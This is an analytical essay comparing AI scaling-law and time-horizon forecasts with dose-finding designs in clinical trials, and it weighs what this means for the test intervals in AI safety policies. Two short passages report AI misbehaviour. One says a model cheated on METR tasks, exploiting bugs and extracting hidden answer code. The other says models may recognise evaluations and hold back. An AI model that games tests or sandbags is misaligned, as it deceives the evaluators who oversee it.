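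The early stop also made the original confidence interval for the exponent far too narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The original constants, without rounding, and the refitted ones give these predictions:

| Parameters and tokens | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 |
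| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 2.2 trillion, 44 trillion (1,000 times Chinchilla's compute) | 1.773 | 1.863 |

The first row is well inside the range of the original experiments, where the two fits are almost identical. At Chinchilla's size their predictions differ by 0.053, which is as much improvement as the refit predicts from a tenfold increase in compute. So a fit can match the small models almost perfectly and still be wrong about a larger one by the equivalent of a tenfold change in compute.

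Chinchilla's main advice still held after the correction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how the results change when the method changes and concluded that the advice is robust.

### Choices that change the fitted law

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, and only 19 provided analysis code. Most reported no meaningful check of the finished law, and only 13 trained models with more than 2 billion parameters. The survey found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a law can be extrapolated.

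They also fitted many laws to three sets of training runs, changing one decision at a time. In one test, they fitted one law only to models with at most 18 tokens per parameter and another only to those with at least 22. For large budgets, the first law put the best ratio below 18 and the second put it above 22, so each placed the optimum within the range of its own data, where the researchers would have expected it. Leaving out the largest models also changed the recommended ratio considerably.

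A formula that fits the available runs better can still forecast worse. *Skaling* (2026) reports two versions of a new formula that fitted one set of runs almost equally well, with R² values of 0.995 and 0.996 (1 is a perfect fit). The version with the higher R² had nearly four times the error of the other in the most distant extrapolation.

There is also no accepted theory that could settle the choice of formula. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is still unclear why loss follows a power law.

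Even so, predictions of loss have a good record. Kaplan's power laws described runs over a very wide range, although the advice drawn from them was wrong. Hoffmann's law led to a better model about four times the size of the largest in the fit. According to *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), Gadre and colleagues found in 2024 that scaling laws remain predictive for models trained on far more data than the optimum.

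### When the slope changes

On a graph with logarithmic scales, a simple power law is a straight line. Some measured curves bend. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for straight segments joined by smooth bends. With one bend, it is

y = E + b × x^(−c_0) × (1 + (x / d)^(1/f))^(−c_1 × f).

Here y is an error rate or loss, and x is the quantity being increased, such as compute. The slope is −c_0 well before the bend at x = d and −(c_0 + c_1) well after it. A small f makes the bend sharp.

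The last factor shows why a sharp bend is hard to predict. The table gives its value for a sharp and a gradual bend when c_1 is 1.

| Scale | Sharp bend (f = 0.1) | Gradual bend (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of d | 0.9999 | 0.67 |
| Twice d | 0.50 | 0.33 |

At half the scale of the sharp bend, the factor lowers the error by only 0.01%, which ordinary variation between training runs would hide. At twice that scale, it cuts the error in half. With the gradual bend, the error is already a third lower at half the scale of the bend, so researchers could detect the bend before reaching it.

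Caballero and colleagues tested whether they could extrapolate past a bend in the scaling curve, using small models that learned to add four-digit numbers. The bend came at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included models trained on at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation with no noise, they needed data up to about 415 examples. They conclude that if a sharp enough bend lies far enough beyond the largest model in the fit, no current method can predict what happens after it.

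The formula works well when the data do include the start of a bend. In tests that fitted it and four simpler formulas to smaller scales and compared their predictions at larger ones, it had the lowest error on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. The next-best formula had the lowest error on 14% and 10%. In one case, the formula accurately predicted test performance at more than 100,000 times the largest scale in the fit. With enough bends it can fit almost any smooth curve, so only tests at scales larger than those in the fit count as evidence for it.

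The loss curve itself can also bend. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits loss with a constant plus two power laws of compute. When both power laws have positive coefficients, the steeper one shrinks faster, so the shallower one dominates as compute grows. A single power law fitted to small models would then predict too much progress, whereas a fit to the early data in the addition task would have predicted too little.

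A single best-fitting curve doesn't show whether either error has occurred. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) therefore proposes a Bayesian method that estimates the uncertainty of the extrapolation. The results depend on which curves the prior allows, just as the results of a CRM trial that averages over several skeletons depend on which skeletons are included.

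### From loss to test scores

Forecasts of test scores have been less reliable. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a common method that first fits loss as a function of compute, then fits the test score as a function of loss. The fitted constants apply only to the model and test used in the fit.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined the second step using existing results for 46 tasks. On 18 tasks (39%), scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores were too noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse with scale or jumped suddenly.

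The text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a question-answering test, RedPajama appeared better when they measured loss on C4 text, and C4 appeared better when they measured it on computer code. They also compared two research groups' results on ten shared tasks and found different trends on three. On CommonsenseQA, for example, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study and followed a clean curve in the other.

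The 39% figure counts tasks that follow one kind of curve. A task with a sudden jump might follow another, so the figure is not a success rate for forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to predict later scores from earlier ones, without assuming any formula. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped (logistic) curves. Both averages are small, but an average can hide a large error on a task where ability rises suddenly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that nobody had tested the earlier methods on hard reasoning problems such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming, which are closer to the abilities that matter for safety.

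Forecasts work better when little besides size changes between the small models and the large one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities as long as their training data are the same. *Predict before you train* (2026), a particle-physics study, kept to one family of models and found that lower loss went with better separation of signals from background across 141 trained models, including five larger ones left out of the fit. Its claim covers only that family, range of compute and set of tests. Developers of commercial language models often change the data from one generation to the next, so it is harder for them to keep other changes small.

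### Scores that hide gradual progress

Some sudden jumps come from the way a test is marked. Suppose an answer has ten steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others, its scores are:

| Accuracy per step | Test score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A developer who saw only the test score might think the first model had no relevant ability. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Schaeffer and colleagues in which apparent jumps became smooth, predictable improvement under measures that give partial credit.

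Partial credit does not remove every jump, according to *Small-Scale Experiments*. Researchers also need to know which steps to score, and a dangerous task may have no agreed list of steps. If there is an agreed list, partial credit would give much earlier warning than pass-or-fail scoring.

### Gains that training compute does not record

Most forecasts put training compute on the horizontal axis, but two models with the same training compute can differ in ability for at least three reasons.

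A scaling-law forecast can go wrong when the split between parameters and data changes. A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now train small models for much longer because they are cheaper to run. Under the refitted formula, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens would have a loss of 2.03, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla, which used the same compute. A forecast that uses the full formula can allow for this difference.

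Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or do particular tasks after the main training run, is harder to include in a scaling-law fit. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that it can change test scores substantially without changing the compute of the main run. The paper therefore estimates the best score attainable at each level of compute instead of the average. The best score is more useful for safety because the most capable version of a model is the one that might be dangerous. But the estimate still reflects the post-training methods that existed when researchers collected the data.

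The third reason is inference compute, the computing power used when the model answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, a hundred independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Someone who can check the answers, for example by running a program, can therefore get results that seem very unlikely from the single-attempt score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* treats the gain from repeated attempts as a separate scaling law, with the number of attempts on the horizontal axis. A forecast based only on training compute would miss this gain.

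Plotting ability against time avoids part of the problem. Epoch AI, which refitted Hoffmann's formula in 2024, combines many tests into a single capabilities index, and the best models' score has risen at a roughly steady rate since 2024. A trend over time includes gains from better data, post-training and inference as well as from larger training runs. It can be a good guide to the next year if all of these continue at a similar pace. But a developer cannot use it to predict what one run with ten times the compute would add, and a steady average could include a sudden jump in a single dangerous skill.

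### From a test score to real ability

The last prediction has the least evidence behind it, because researchers rarely have a measure of real ability to compare with test scores. Scores can rise without any gain in ability if the training data contain the test questions. Hoffmann and colleagues warned of this when comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, since Chinchilla had trained on four times as much data, and they gave less weight to the tests most likely to be affected. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites the related problem that training on the tested tasks can make scores look more predictable.

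Ability can also grow in ways that the chosen tests do not measure. Kaplan and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020, comparing loss to the size of an economy, whose smooth growth does not help predict which technologies will appear. A developer could therefore predict the next model's loss accurately and still not know whether the model will have a particular dangerous ability.

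## Forecasts of AI capability close to a danger threshold

Forecasting practical ability from training compute requires predicting loss and test scores first. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, skips these steps. It measures the length of the tasks a system can complete, in the time a skilled person would need, and compares systems by release date. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

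### A response curve for AI systems

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. If t is the length of a task, the chance of success is

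p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

METR fits a separate two-parameter logistic curve to each AI system. The curve has the same form as the one used in dose-finding trials, with task length in place of dose and success in place of toxicity, but it falls because success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR then plots the time horizons from these curves against the systems' release dates and fits an exponential trend. A forecast can therefore be wrong because a logistic curve gives the wrong time horizon or because the trend changes.

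A 50% success rate can include tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed at another third. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Running the same tasks again therefore adds little information. Repeated attempts also help an AI system less than the formula for independent attempts in the previous section implies.

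### Why the 80% point depends more on the curve

The task length at which a system succeeds with probability p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 50%, the term in brackets is 1 and the slope has no effect. At 80%, the length is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the slope matters a great deal. These three curves all have a 50% time horizon of 12 hours:

| Slope β | 80% time horizon | Predicted success, 1-minute task | Predicted success, 167-hour task |
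|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 hours | 98% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 2.1 hours | 99.5% | 11% |
| 1.0 | 3.0 hours | 99.9% | 7% |

The first row is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The model's 50% time horizon was about 12 hours and its 80% time horizon was about 70 minutes.

In a logistic curve, the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles, and a strong system almost never fails a very short task. Real systems sometimes do fail such tasks. In a maximum-likelihood fit, a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50%. A few failures on very short tasks therefore make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% point and can raise the 50% point.

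In a March post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Similarly, in the two-parameter CRM, an additional DLT at a low dose can flatten the curve and raise the recommended dose.

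### Results that move with the analysis

In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements (METR, 2026). The March 2026 post reported how far reasonable changes to the analysis move the 50% time horizon.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Removing a penalty on steep slopes | Up to 20% lower for recent systems |
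| Using other curve shapes | Up to 35% lower for recent systems |
| Using only the private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 (7 hours 11 minutes) |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower for recent systems |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest systems, but possibly anywhere from 0 to 60% |

The first row corrects a mistake in METR's fitting procedure, which until 3 March 2026 penalised steep slopes and so made every curve slightly too shallow. The strongest systems succeed at most of the tasks, so their curves cross 50% near or beyond the longest ones. Making these curves shallower moved the crossing to longer tasks, which made the systems' time horizons too long.

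The last row matters most for long tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where no timed attempt is available, 80% of researchers' estimates come within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times therefore probably include some whose length METR has overestimated.

Of the curves METR compared, the one with the same slope for every AI system best predicted results on held-out tasks. Estimating a separate slope for each system apparently added more noise than accuracy. The same reasoning supports using one-parameter models in small trials.

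Nguyen and Fithian kept the common slope but let the relation between task length and difficulty bend. In their fit, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so an AI system's time horizon can grow from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curves predicted held-out tasks better than the logistic curve did, mainly for systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, all the fits nearly coincide, so the improvement corrects the early part of METR's graph but does little for forecasts, which start from the latest systems. Nguyen and Fithian also see no prior reason why tasks longer than the existing ones should follow the same relation.

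### Too few long tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. The January version of the test, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more and only 5 take 16 hours or more. None takes more than 30 hours, so the 17% success rate for 167-hour tasks in the table above is pure extrapolation.

With so few long tasks, a handful can change the result. Opus 4.6 has a much shorter time horizon when only the private tasks are counted, because it did very well on a few public ones. On one of these, Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 100%, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had 0%. METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the answers, and thinks the difference in time horizon reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

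*How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, gives an earlier example of a poor fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and at none lasting two to four, but the logistic curve put the task length at which it would succeed half the time at only 59 minutes.

By May 2026, the strongest systems had reached the end of the range that METR's tasks could measure reliably. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It cautioned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. To measure stronger systems, METR first has to create longer tasks and find out how long they take people.

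### One system with three time horizons

The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends mostly on how METR scores cheating. The model sometimes exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
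|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. In the rViscumin trial, reclassifying one patient's side effect moved the next dose by one step. Here, the rule for classifying results matters more than any modelling choice METR tested in March.

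METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still had to judge whether the model had reached the level that OpenAI calls Critical for AI self-improvement, and it concluded that the model had not. METR based this conclusion partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This may well have been the best available evidence, but a trend is weakest as evidence about whether a new system has departed from it.

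### From a time horizon to a date

Suppose a developer wanted to know when the 50% time horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of working time. Nobody has set this as a danger threshold, and it serves here only as an illustration. From 12 hours, the number of doublings is

log2(167 / 12) = 3.8.

METR's January data give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. At that pace, 3.8 doublings take about 340 days. At 207 days per doubling, close to the seven-month pace in the original paper, the same 3.8 doublings take about 790 days. The next table also varies the uncertain starting point, using other estimates for Opus 4.6.

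| Starting 50% time horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Days at 89 per doubling | Days at 207 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (lower end of the 95% interval) | 5.0 | 440 | 1,030 |
| 7.2 hours (private tasks only) | 4.5 | 400 | 940 |
| 12 hours (METR's estimate) | 3.8 | 340 | 790 |
| 66 hours (upper end of the interval) | 1.3 | 120 | 280 |

The forecast also depends on the required success rate. If the developer cared about 80% success instead, the starting point would be about 70 minutes, and reaching the threshold would take 7.2 doublings, or roughly 640 days at the faster pace and 1,480 days at the slower one.

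Uncertainty in human completion times affects the starting point of a forecast based on METR's data more than its pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could move the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time. If METR used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, the doubling time might change, but the analysis could not test whether it had.

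A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about 110 days at the faster pace. In the 167-hour example, this is much less than the 450 days between the forecasts at the two paces, so a forecast this far from a threshold depends mainly on the pace. If the threshold were 24 hours, only one doubling away, the same factor would be larger than the remaining distance, and the developer might not know whether the system had already crossed the threshold.

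### A cyber trend that was too slow

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a test system. It uses an 80% success rate and allows 2.5 million tokens per task, so that results stay comparable over time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first pace multiplies the time horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9.

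In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since "substantially exceeded" both trends. The February trend had seemed stable because leaving out any one earlier model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check can show that no single model determines the fit, but not whether the next model will follow the trend.

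AISI considered it too early to tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It also could not measure the size of the jump well. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps the trend measurable, but the resulting estimates understate what the models can do.

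OpenAI's cybersecurity risk ratings for its own models rose quickly in the same year. On 5 February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level, as a precaution. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the next level up, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model. In the roughly seven months between the High and Critical designations, the time horizon would have not quite doubled under the trend AISI had estimated in November, and would have grown by a factor of about 2.7 under the February trend.

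This comparison does not test AISI's trend, because OpenAI does not define its levels by task length. The dates are also those of OpenAI's decisions, and since the February designation was precautionary, the abilities may have appeared earlier or later.

Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, also underestimated progress in early 2026. On 14 January, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would grow from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which implied that more than half of the predicted doublings had already occurred. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative, but noted that the estimate's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours made it hard to interpret.

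### Forecasts that were too high for real work

Other forecasts have been too high, at least when judged by work inside AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real internal tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's results with Epoch AI's capabilities index gives task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

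Part of this gap comes from the way METR measures task length. The professionals it times are new to each task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast, which would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. METR's tasks are also well specified and scored automatically, and METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier work. A forecast that is right about the benchmark could therefore be far too high for real research.

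OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for tasks that agents attempt on their own. The last two columns below come from drawing a logistic curve through each month's two success rates, with each group of tasks at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale.

| Month in 2026 | Success, 2 to 4 hours | Success, 4 to 8 hours | Implied 50% point | Implied 80% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
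| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% point grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% point hardly moved because the curve became shallower. A forecaster could use the same four numbers to argue for rapid progress or for almost none. The 80% values are less reliable than the 50% values because they lie far below two hours and depend entirely on the logistic form.

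Success also depends on the type of task, not only its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

### Longer tasks and an uncertain pace

In November 2026, METR released a new version of its time horizon graph with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but AI systems remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. For example, METR asked the systems to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.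 Adding longer tasks extends the curve's range, but the curve still doesn't describe abilities that depend on something other than task length.

The pace of progress could change. After METR's January update, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth of about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer grow so fast. Progress could speed up if AI systems do more of the research. Naam writes that METR found Anthropic's internal capability index rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, and judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

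Outsiders can do little to settle this disagreement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the researchers who saw it.

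## What carries over to the size of AI scaling steps

A developer can choose how much larger to make the next AI system without being able to forecast what a much larger one will be able to do. Investigators in a phase I trial make a similar choice of dose after each cohort, and the CRM often lets them choose well even when its dose-toxicity curve is wrong. This works because the trial keeps observing patients near the target dose, accepts some harm there, can lower the dose again, and needs the curve to fit only around that dose.

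Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI scaling with dose-escalation designs. The nearest works compare AI with drug development more broadly. Clinical Leader (2026) describes a framework that maps the four phases of clinical trials onto the introduction of AI in healthcare. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* estimates that safety and quality account for about 50 to 90% of research and development costs for drugs and a low single-digit percentage for AI. Neither concerns fitted curves, so the comparison below is an untested inference from the evidence on each field.

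### Observing near the target

When a CRM trial settles on one dose, most of its patients receive that dose, and their results correct the curve there. A developer can likewise test one AI system many times. But most tasks in METR's data had the same outcome on every attempt, so the equivalent of the number of patients is the number of different tasks rather than the number of attempts, and long, difficult tasks are in the shortest supply.

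A trial can test a dose again in new patients and add their results to the earlier ones, but AI developers seldom train the same system twice. The next system usually differs in data and post-training as well as size, so results from successive systems do not accumulate the way results at one dose do.

Test results may also be misleading. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. If a model holds back when it recognises a test, adding more tasks of the same kind will not correct the estimate.

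### Accepting some harm

Investigators with a target of 25% expect about one in four patients at the MTD to have a DLT, and they can't fit the curve without those DLTs.

AI developers cannot use this approach for the harm they most want to avoid. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. No developer could aim for a 25% rate of such events, or wait for a few of them before fitting a curve. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence about a much stronger system, just as the absence of DLTs in a few patients at the lowest dose is weak evidence about the highest dose.

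Developers therefore measure success on test tasks, which usually does no harm in itself. They can, for example, observe a 20% success rate on simulated attacks and fit a curve to it, but they must then judge what success rate would make the system dangerous outside the test. More testing makes the measured rate more precise but does not correct a threshold set in the wrong place.

### Going back down

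Most dose-finding designs have explicit rules for limiting and reversing a step. In *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (2025), for example, the recommended dose has to meet a safety criterion. If it does not, the next cohort receives the highest dose that does, and if no dose meets the criterion, the trial ends.

A developer can also withdraw a system. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model passed the next danger level during training, the company would immediately lock down its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and consider deleting them. Withdrawal works only if nobody has stolen a copy and the model has not done lasting damage. Anthropic also warned in the policy that merely possessing some models could be dangerous. In a trial, too high a dose harms the patients who receive it, but the investigators can spare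 later patients.

Competition also makes a step down less effective in AI than in a dose-escalation trial, where no rival gives patients the next dose while the investigators wait. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the world could become less safe. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to continue, but it is true that one developer's pause does not lower the capability of the strongest system in use.

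### Needing the curve only locally

The CRM's errors at distant doses are often harmless because the trial compares the current dose with its neighbours. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to train a slightly larger model needs the curve only over a short range. However, a template safety policy from METR would have developers use scaling laws to forecast how much training compute their models would need to exceed danger thresholds. If the forecast is a thousand times today's compute, it depends almost entirely on a part of the curve where there is no data.

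Compute is also a poor equivalent of dose. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that recent events have undermined regulators' assumption that progress comes mainly from larger pretraining runs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms double effective compute, the compute a run would have needed without the improvements, about every nine months. At that rate, a developer's effective compute would quadruple in 18 months even if it bought no more chips, whereas a patient's assigned dose does not rise on its own.

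Taking small steps and evaluating the system after each one addresses much of this problem. If the next system is only a few times larger, the developer extrapolates over a short distance and can refit the curve before going further. The developer can also count better algorithms and post-training toward the size of the step. This approach relies on the assumption that abilities do not jump when the inputs grow gradually. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adopts a qualified form of that assumption. Anthropic lists possible sudden changes with scale as another limitation of its risk assessment.

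### Two curves with the same past

An invented example shows how much difference small steps can make. Suppose that AI systems succeed at 1, 2 and 4% of a set of hazardous test tasks at 1, 10 and 100 times some base amount of compute. A logistic curve in log compute, with odds of success that double for every tenfold increase in compute, fits all three results after rounding. A 4% success rate means odds of 1 to 24, so on this curve two more tenfold increases would bring the odds to 4 to 24, a success rate of 14%.

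Now suppose that the slope triples at about 316 times the base compute, halfway between 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic scale. From there, the odds grow eightfold with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10,000 times the base, they are

(1/24) × 2^0.5 × 8^1.5 = 4/3,

which is a success rate of 57%.

| Compute, relative to base | Steady curve | Bent curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 2% | 2% |
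| 100 | 4% | 4% |
| 400 | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| 1,600 | 8.8% | 20.3% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% | 57.1% |

If the developer considers a success rate of 20% dangerous, the steady curve reaches it at about 38,000 times the base compute and the bent one at about 1,570 times. The threshold is therefore at either 380 or 16 times the compute of the largest system tested so far. Testing that system or smaller ones more thoroughly cannot show which curve is right, because the two are identical up to 316 times the base.

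A single tenfold step can distinguish the steady curve from the bent one if the developer tests the system on about 150 independent tasks. At 1,000 times the base, the steady curve predicts a success rate of 8% and the bent curve 14%, so the system would complete an average of 11.5 tasks under the first and 21.4 under the second. If the developer takes 16 or more successes as a sign of the bend, the chance of a false alarm is 12% and the chance of missing a real bend is 8%. With 30 tasks and a cutoff of four successes, these chances rise to 20% and 36%.

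By comparison, Anthropic's 2023 policy listed only five placeholder tasks for its test of autonomous abilities. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and reached the warning level if it passed half the tasks. Checking for a warning level can take fewer tasks than measuring a slope, but five would be far too few to detect this bend.

A smaller step makes the bend harder to see. At 400 times the base compute, the curves differ by less than one percentage point, and telling them apart with a 10% chance of either error would take about 5,500 tasks. After another fourfold step, about 60 tasks would be enough, but the success rate on the bent curve would be 20.3%, just over the threshold. Fourfold steps here keep the overshoot small but don't give an early warning. A developer that went straight from 100 to 10,000 times the base would discover the bend at a success rate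 of 57%.

Even a fourfold step can be too large if the bend is sharp enough. If the slope rose tenfold at the bend instead of tripling, a fourfold step from there would raise the success rate from 6% to 79%.

### Step rules in the early safety policies

Anthropic described testing at regular intervals as compute scales up as one of the two main parts of its 2023 policy. The table gives the testing intervals from that policy, its first major revision, and the first frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None of these rules is still in force in this form.

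| Policy | Increase in effective compute between tests | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | – |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of post-training improvements |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is the source for its figure of a test at every doubling. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed this as better than Anthropic's fourfold steps. Anthropic had suggested that higher danger levels might also require a test at every doubling.

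Anthropic combined its testing interval with a safety buffer. It aimed to set the warning level so that a model would need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the warning level at one test and have four times the compute at the next, but it would still need 1.5 times more to become dangerous. Anthropic would pause training if the necessary protections were not ready.

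The buffer is a multiple of compute, but the test measures a success rate, so the company needs a curve to convert one into the other. In the example above, the steady curve puts the warning level for a 20% threshold at 13%, the success rate it predicts with one-sixth of the compute. The bent curve is three times as steep, so the same two success rates are only 1.8 times apart in compute (the cube root of 6). That gap is smaller than one fourfold step, so a model could go from below the warning level to above the threshold between two tests. This could happen even if compute only doubled between tests, since the success rate would be 12% at 800 times the base compute and over 20% at 1,600 times.

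Effective compute depends on a fitted curve too. Anthropic proposed tracking it with measures such as a model's loss. The fitting error in the original Chinchilla formula shifted a large model's predicted loss about as much as a tenfold change in compute would, which is more than a fourfold scaling step.

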